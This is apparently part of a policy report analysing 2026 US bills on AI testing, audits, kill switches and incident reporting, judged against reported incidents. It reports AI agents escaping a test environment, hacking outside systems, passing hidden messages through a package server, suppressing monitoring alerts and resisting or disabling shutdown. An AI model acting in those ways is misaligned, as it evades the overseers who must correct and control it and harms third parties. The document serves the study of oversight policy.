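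Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the Accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the task force's vice chairs, can sue companies for deceiving the public about their practices, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken such general commitments.

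### A regulator run by the industry

Another proposal would create an industry-run regulator for AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it through fees. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. He has cited finance as a field in which regulators and industry worked out risk models together, according to El Cronista.

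FINRA has two advantages that the Accord lacks. Federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so a firm cannot leave when it dislikes a decision. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would need both features to be much more than the Accord with a permanent staff. It could then pay for expert examiners whom no single company had hired, and update its rules faster than Congress can. It might also get franker reports from companies than an intelligence agency would. The government would still get its information second-hand, from whatever the supervising agency was allowed to inspect in the regulator's files.

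The comparison with finance is weakest on the number of companies being regulated. FINRA can discipline one of its thousands of members without endangering its own budget, but an AI regulator might depend on six or seven companies for nearly all its money and most of its expertise. Those companies would have some reason to be strict with one another, since a disaster at one could bring harsh laws for all. But they might also agree on rules that suited them and that a smaller rival could not afford to follow.

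### Whether private auditors could do the job

An AI developer would pay its own auditor and could replace it, a conflict of interest that accounting firms have long had. The FRONTIER Act would limit this conflict by barring a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring fees that depend on the findings. To get a license, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. But the developer would still choose the verifier, and a verifier that wanted its contract renewed would have reason not to be too demanding. The Under Secretary could avoid much of this problem by assigning verifiers and paying them from fees collected from developers, but the bill does not provide for that.

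A company can influence auditors without paying them. OpenAI did not pay METR's investigators, but it limited what they could examine and publish. A legal right to records, with fines for companies that refuse access, would help more with this than a ban on conflicts of interest. Companies that hire auditors under the Accord can set almost any terms.

Fathom, an organization that advocates independent verification, likes that the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar case for flexibility. With several verifiers to choose from, however, companies could pick the most lenient. To discourage lenient reviews, the bill would revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified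 the failure and the company ignored its advice. This would punish bad work only after a failure, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three capable verifiers existed.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers to be careful, because the bill protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was merely careless would risk only its license and reputation. Some protection is probably necessary, though, because a single disaster could bankrupt any firm that took the job.

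Auditors with enough skill may be harder to find than honest ones. METR's short investigation at OpenAI involved more transcripts than its investigators could read, and a verifier would have to follow one of the largest developers all year. Many qualified people have worked for AI companies, which could count against them under a strict independence rule. Collin Burns lost his job as head of CAISI over similar concerns. Outside specialists also make mistakes, as Irregular's part in Anthropic's incidents showed.

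The bill would let verifiers hire subcontractors and require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients, so the assessments would never begin if nobody qualified.

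Neither the bill nor the Accord solves the problem of security clearances. The government's benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so a developer that knew its model's results could not lawfully show them to an auditor who lacked a clearance. A verifier might therefore approve a company's protections against cyberattacks without knowing that the NSA had found a way around them. Gottheimer gives this as a reason for the government to do the testing itself. Congress could instead have the government clear a few people at each verifier, but a top secret clearance usually takes months, and the companies that signed the Accord had four weeks to hire their auditors.

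## Incident reports and emergency shutdown orders

Other bills cover incidents that government testing and private audits fail to prevent. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model after an incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act and a Senate bill for Pentagon suppliers would require companies to report incidents within days. Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which also mandates testing, would invite companies to report voluntarily.

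### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23. They acted in light of OpenAI's admission two days earlier, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But the bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters were probably not thinking of an agent that escapes from a test.

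The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. It covers such a system only if the company running it offers it to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that sold nothing would therefore have no duties. If a company sells one such model and keeps another for internal use, the bill is unclear on whether the company's duties extend to the second.

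As computing gets cheaper, it takes more computation to reach a threshold set in dollars. Suppose a chip performs 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 67 million chip-hours and cost $133 million, so the bill would apply. If the rent fell to $1, the same training would cost $67 million, and the bill might no longer cover the model, though it would be just as dangerous. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

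The department would act through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days, CISA would have to write rules requiring each company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. A company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Any of these events would count:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
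- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission.

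Only the second kind requires harm. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That conduct would be of the third or fourth kind, if the bill covers internal models at all.

### Events during tests

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a company that had to report every instance might test less.

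The bill leaves unclear whether its exclusion for testing covers an agent that starts in a test and gets into someone else's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, so the exclusion arguably ends when the environment no longer contains the model. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so a company could argue that everything an agent does during an evaluation is part of the evaluation. A court might accept either reading. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence stating that the exclusion does not cover conduct affecting systems outside the test.

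### What an order would involve

The homeland security secretary could issue an order after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take intermediate steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

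A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through audits, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews, and could subpoena documents and testimony. The preserved records would also help anyone trying to reconstruct what the model had done.

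The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The reporting deadline is poorly suited to an emergency power. A company that learned on March 1 that its model was resisting shutdown could wait until March 16 to report it, and the department could act sooner only if it heard from someone else. The secretary also could not issue an order based on a credible risk alone, because one of the listed events would have to happen first.

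### Objections to shutdown orders

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model may know that people can switch it off, and may copy itself to other machines, hide its motives or disable the switch. Models have already tried all three. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, but by then the switch has failed, and a switch on the company's servers cannot stop copies running elsewhere. A switch would work best for closed models whose weights have not leaked. Rep. Ted Lieu emphasized closed-weight models on CNBC on August 6, arguing that Congress had to pass the bill this year because such models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

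Companies can already turn their models off without a new law. Anthropic shut down two of its models within hours in June, but only under a government order. Lawmakers cite the OpenAI break-in as evidence that safety planning cannot rest on companies' promises alone, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

The June episode also shows how unpredictable such a power could be, a complaint made in the August letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His bill would be clearer than export controls because it names the triggers, the officials and the route of appeal, and requires a report to Congress on every order. But one trigger, hiding an "intention" from a monitor, is vague. Orders would also have no expiry date, whereas suspensions under the FRONTIER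 Act would lapse unless renewed. And the Kill Switch Act would not stop an administration from using export controls instead.

Shutting down a model that a hospital or a power company relies on could itself do damage. The bill requires CISA to consider this when it writes the rules. Moving customers to a backup system would help, but if the backup is an earlier version of the same model, it might have the same fault.

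Moran responded to the worry that the bill would hold the technology back by saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". In normal times, the bill mostly requires a company to be able to turn its product off, which is a modest burden for one with half a billion dollars in AI revenue.

### Seven days to the Commerce Department

Moran had already introduced a bill to get information to the government faster. He is the only sponsor of H.R. 9477, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), before any of the summer's break-ins became public. He called the bill an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

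The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to report an event listed in the bill after it knows, or reasonably believes, that the event has happened. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers, based on abilities or other thresholds.

The list includes theft of a model's weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems. Even without an incident, a developer would have to report that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with building weapons of mass destruction, or that it had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. The government could therefore learn about a dangerous model months before its release, if the developer had tested for the danger.

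The exemption for behavior during tests is much narrower than in the Kill Switch Act. A developer could leave such behavior out of its reports only if the sole cause was an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behavior did not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment. An agent that cheated on a test of something else would not meet the first condition. The developer itself would judge whether the third was met, and an optimistic developer could withhold a good deal from the government.

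Developers must also report near misses, which are listed events that were reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and were avoided only because of luck or someone outside the company. For example, if an agent sent malicious software to a power company and an employee there happened to delete it, the developer would have to report the incident. If the developer's own filter had caught the software, the near-miss clause would not apply, though the developer might still have to report the agent's behavior on other grounds.

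Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees about a reported incident that posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. They could learn of it as late as nine days after the developer did, but the bill also requires the department to set shorter deadlines for such cases. A violation could cost up to $2 million a day.

In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local agency could use the information to regulate or punish that developer. Officials could still use the information to prevent harm. Prosecutors could still bring a case with evidence they had found independently, though they might have trouble proving that they had found it that way.

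### The bill for Pentagon suppliers

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29. The bill relies on the military's buying power instead of a general rule. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it covers companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that has.

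These suppliers would have 72 hours to report acute national security risks, such as the theft of model weights. They would have seven days to report material weaknesses in a model and worrying behavior, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, any past evasions of safeguards and any "unprompted autonomous actions", and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Banks said this would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats".

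The regular certification is useful because a company must answer even when it has nothing new to announce. But a developer could avoid the rules by not doing military work. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it made with eight companies in May, so the bill might not cover Anthropic, one of the leading developers, unless a supplier used its models or its earlier contract counted. Also in May, a House subcommittee proposed a separate Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents, with protection for people who report them (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026).

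| Bill | Who receives reports | Company's deadline | When Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | 15 days | After an order, with no fixed deadline |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce | 7 days, or less for imminent harm | Within 48 hours of the gravest reports |
| S. 5601 | Defense | 72 hours for acute risks, 7 days for worrying behavior | Within 7 days of an acute-risk notice |
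| Secure AI Development Act | NIST | None (voluntary) | No set notice; a public database |

### Voluntary reports and the lesson from aviation

Sen. Mark Warner's office says the reporting system in his bill is modeled on aviation's. Warner's 2024 bill with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, already included a public database of voluntary reports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024). The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* also relies on voluntary reports to NIST.

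The Senate text of Warner's current bill would give NIST a year to create a confidential channel for reporting confirmed or suspected incidents. An event would count if it materially increased the risk to life, health, property or the environment, even if it harmed no one. After consulting the developer, NIST would publish selected cases without identifying those affected, unless they consented.

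American aviation adopted such a system after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The program now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

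Warner's version also sends reports to a neutral agency and keeps them confidential, but its section on reporting gives no protection from penalties. NIST would be less neutral than NASA, because the bill also has it decide whether developers have broken the testing rule. Confidentiality is harder to provide for a handful of leading developers than for thousands of pilots, since a description of an incident may be enough to identify the company.

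Most aviation reports come from individuals. Warner's bill invites reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers, but does not mention a developer's employees acting on their own. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub and asked where a whistleblower would go. Under the bill, an engineer who saw a near miss that managers did not want to report would still have no clear place to report it.

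Experience in cybersecurity suggests that voluntary reporting could miss many AI incidents. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang in 2022, it found that only about 20 percent of the victims had gone to law enforcement. These victims had much less to hide than a company whose own model has misbehaved. Congress passed a law the same year directing CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In AI, Anthropic searched for its incidents and published them though no law required it to, but if California's complaint is right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control. OpenAI might have reported more of them through a confidential channel.

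On this evidence, Moran's bill is more likely than Warner's to bring out the near misses that a developer knows about. It makes reporting compulsory and borrows the aviation system's protection against punishment based on the report, which Warner's reporting section lacks. A voluntary channel would still be useful for odd behavior that fits no legal definition, and for people outside the companies. Aviation uses both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them.

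Companies also need to learn from one another, as TWA's pilots needed United's warning. Sen. Jim Banks and others have proposed the CATS Act, which would let AI companies share information about risks, including loss of control, without breaking antitrust law. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

Incident reports help only if someone acts on them. Before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, safety data had pointed to more than 15,000 near misses there between helicopters and airliners in about three years. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to respond properly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year after the crash, Sen. Mark Warner co-sponsored a bill to review the FAA's safety management (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Review and Strengthen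 FAA’s Safety Management System*, 2026). His AI bill would have NIST identify the causes of the incidents it reviews, but NIST could not make developers fix them. A separate proposal from November, described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), might create an investigator closer to the NTSB if Congress gave the board the power to obtain companies' records.

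## The Senate negotiations over power to test and block models

While other members of Congress introduced bills, three senators with more power to pass one negotiated in private. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, largely decides what reaches the Senate floor. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that houses CAISI. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was the senior Democrat in the talks. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

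Pressure on the Senate negotiators was growing. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 14, AI stocks fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

### What the senators were considering

The senators had published no text by then, and most of the known terms come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Publicly, the three had agreed on little beyond the subject. Cruz wrote on X that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Read literally, that would leave out hacking by an escaped agent, which had happened in July. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without hurting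 the country in the AI race. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The anonymous accounts go much further. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. Reuters reported on September 15 that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking these precautions, and could send government auditors to test its products. The report did not specify when the secretary could ask for proof, or whether "products" would include a model that a company used only internally.

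Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable" either. American courts have a well-known test for this in negligence cases, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In its modern form, a precaution is required if

C < Δp × L,

where C is its cost, Δp is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the loss if the harm happens. Suppose that monitoring every dangerous test costs $5 million a year and makes a $1 billion cyberattack one percentage point less likely. The expected saving is $10 million, so a company that did without the monitoring would be careless. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would weigh the benefits of the whole model against its risks, but this test looks only at the cost of one more precaution, so a very profitable model would get no extra leeway. Nobody has reported whether the senators had this test in mind.

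The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. The effect of that power would depend heavily on whether officials could block a model before going to court or would have to persuade a judge first. Acting first would be faster in an emergency, but requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Cruz later said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, but did not specify whether they would rule before or after a model was blocked.

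The measure's section on the courts would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist.

### Trump's position and the recess

On September 14 President Trump said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord. His administration had used one such authority, export controls, to force Anthropic's models offline in June, so he may see little need for a new power that would involve a judge.

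The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, MeriTalk reported. There were several reasons. According to Stan, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Senators also disagreed about the states' role, since Cruz wanted a federal standard to address "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", which many Democrats wanted to keep. Before the August recess, Cruz had canceled a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, to concentrate on child safety. Republicans probably also saw little to gain from a difficult vote weeks before an election, with Trump apparently unwilling to sign.

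Warner, Schatz and Kim had tried a quicker route with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Cruz blocked it. PYMNTS connects the bill with voters' growing anxiety about AI and executives' warnings about rogue agents. In late November, Schatz said that the risks were imminent and that putting the matter off until the following year was "absolutely indefensible" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

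### Cantwell's framework

Reuters' sources said Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had weighed in on the legislation, but she was not a negotiator. On October 7 she released her own six-part framework. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said it has no legislative text and could become more than one bill.

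Under Cantwell's framework, NIST would write enforceable standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Federal rules would therefore apply to developers' testing environments as well as their models. Open-source models would have specialized standards. Cantwell's position had hardened since February, when she co-sponsored Todd Young's bill for voluntary practices.

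Government and outside experts would test models continuously. The aide suggested that officials with national security expertise should test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from tests. This division would ease the problem of security clearances, because the most secret work would stay with the government. It would work less well for hacking, because the July agents' ability to break into systems and their willingness to do so were both part of the danger.

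Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access needed to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. Congress would have to decide whether that means running the model, reading internal records or both. Companies would also have to disclose material risks and report incidents, including loss of control over an agent and "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal but would have to be worked out later. Cantwell also proposed a secure line to China, like the Cold War "red phone" to Moscow, for AI incidents that threaten either country or international security.

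The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, thought a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies showed that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

### Examiners inside the companies

A more intrusive plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, appeared in November without a named author. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, used similar language on November 25, when he called for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now". The similarity suggests the plan may be his but does not prove it.

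The plan starts with a scale of hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. Biologists already use a similar scale, under which a laboratory studying the Ebola virus needs the protections of biosafety level 4, the highest. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to produce the AI version, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test it against real incidents. The scale would be published, whereas the threshold for hacking ability under the White House's framework is classified.

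Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models and review safeguards while the models were being built. The plan cites as examples federal oversight of big banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who monitor production inside weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but only for national security purposes, not to influence content moderation or business decisions.

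An examiner at OpenAI in June could have asked why agents were passing messages through a package server. The examiner could also have seen the research prototype, even though OpenAI never planned to release it. How well such examinations worked would depend largely on whether a handful of officials could keep up with thousands of agents.

The plan is vaguer about what examiners could do once they found a problem. They would "identify and address" risks, but the plan does not explicitly empower them to stop a test or a release. This matters because examiners can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

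A separate part of the plan would require suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to have documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment, and to disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government. According to the plan, legal protections written for conventional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability and penalties.

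Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already proposed government examiners in August. Under the blueprint in ARI (2026), the examiners would check that each developer was following binding federal standards. Accredited private verifiers could help later, but only once the market for them was robust enough to resist capture by the developers.

### The coalition letter

On September 16, while the Senate talks were under way, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They called their demands a minimum, in the letter posted by ARI (2026):

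- The government, not the companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluation of models and of their development must be mandatory.
- Federal rules must be a floor, so that states can add stricter ones.

The reported Senate terms would have met these demands only in part. Government auditors are independent of the companies, but a duty to act "reasonably" is not a government-set standard, and a company could argue that its own practices were reasonable. The override of state laws contradicted the third demand. The signatories also complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and a review held only before release would do little to change that.

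### The industry's response

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals of any developer. In October its representatives were circulating a draft bill among members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each laboratory and its models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

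Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet much the same damage and casualty thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic, which lost two models for nearly three weeks in June without a hearing, has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval before any suspension.

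The draft would override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so whether its position has changed depends on whether this bill is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order without going to a judge first.

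On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline that went further. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access". The November framework would also place examiners inside companies, but they would be federal staff. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the outline as more detailed than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI had proposed. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence and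 pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI's risks.

It is unclear how much binding oversight the other companies would accept, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The next Congress

From January, Democrats will have a 56-44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House as a result of the midterms. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on December 1, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become House speaker.

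Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire is to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA's parent department. Cantwell is in line to return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which she led from 2021 to 2025. As chair, she would have a strong say over any bill that relied on NIST. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names Warner as the potential chair of the Intelligence Committee. That post would help him if he revived his July bill for testing by the NSA.

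Hassan wants to bar companies from releasing models until they prove they have safeguards against use in planning terrorist attacks, as she explained in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). At her request, the Government Accountability Office had undercover investigators pose as attackers on four AI services, and they got detailed instructions from each within about 12 hours. Her rule would require proof from developers before every release, whereas under the September proposal the commerce secretary would have had to ask. Developers can show that their safeguards stop known jailbreaks, but they can hardly prove that nobody will find a new one.

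Schumer's office promised an "ambitious AI agenda" for January, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats had not decided how to handle it, and John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to cover the whole subject. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

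The Associated Press reported that as of December 4 there was no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill. The leading proposals included federal standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Lawmakers still disagreed about state laws. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place.

Trump's veto remains the biggest obstacle. If every member voted, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override it. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold 259 House seats, 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches might attract that much support, but stronger rules currently would not. He suggests putting money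 for CAISI into a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill.

Wiblin also wants committees to question company staff under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. The new chairs could start this questioning in January without Trump's signature.

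## Which proposals would have covered the July incidents

None of the bills was law in July 2026, so this section assumes that each had passed early enough for its offices to be open and its regulations finished by then. What officials learned about a test would have depended on whether the bill covered the model, whether any duty had begun when the test ran, and how soon the developer had to report to them.

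### OpenAI's test and the duties tied to release

OpenAI's two models were at different stages of release. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached selected customers on June 26, and by July 21 it was the company's latest publicly available model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI called the prototype "pre-release" in its first announcement, which made the incident look like a stronger argument for testing before release than it was.

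Warner's bill would cover both models because its definition depends on what a model can do. But the duty to give the NSA access is narrower. Under the U.S. Senate text, it falls due 21 days before a company "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. For Sol, the deadline would have been June 5, or about mid-June if only the public launch counted. Either way, the NSA would have had the model for at least three weeks before OpenAI's agents got out on July 8. The prototype would never have had a deadline.

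The rest of the bill makes it hard to argue that running a model in data centers in several states is enough to put it into interstate commerce. The section's heading refers to public release, the registry is for models "available to the public", and the daily fine applies only while a model is available through commerce. The FRONTIER Act covers internal models because it applies to models "made available or used" in commerce, not just those made available, according to the US House of Representatives text.

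Warner wanted agencies to have visibility "throughout the process", but his bill would not have provided it for either model. The NSA would have had access to Sol but could not have seen OpenAI's tests, and it would have had no access to the prototype or information about it. A developer could choose to give access earlier than the bill requires.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill also ties review to a model's release. For a 30-day review to end before the June 26 preview, OpenAI would have had to submit Sol by May 27, along with information about its training and safety tests. That information might still have left out the training runs where the trouble began. According to OpenAI, agents first turned the package server into a message board during training runs for research models that the company did not intend to release.

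The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could have covered the prototype, because it would let the Energy Department request a model's weights and code before its release. The Senate text directs the department's program to "systematically collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". The prototype would have had to exceed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, which is likely if Sol did, since OpenAI calls the two comparable in scale. But the department would also have had to know that the prototype existed and ask for it within weeks, because the training runs for OpenAI's new research models began only in May and June.

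The government had access to Sol before the preview, so for that model a mandate would mainly have added a fixed date and access to the weights. Neither the June order nor CAISI's agreements required OpenAI to disclose the prototype.

### Duties that start with an incident

OpenAI's internal test was not a deployment under the FRONTIER Act, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The definition also excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". Without that exclusion, a developer that gave an outside tester access to a new model would have to publish its report on the model immediately, and might refuse access as a result.

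The exclusion does not affect incident reports, which a developer must file whether or not it has deployed the model. The developer has 72 hours to report after learning enough for "a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. "Loss of control of such model" counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is harmed.

The bill does not define loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, interprets the term to include any escape from a sandbox. The institute plans to ask the sponsors to write that reading into the bill, so it evidently considers the point unsettled. It complains that a report needs to give little more than the date, why the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and that the office receiving the report has no subpoena power. For a company of OpenAI's size, the Under Secretary could at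 least order an extra assessment by the company's verifier.

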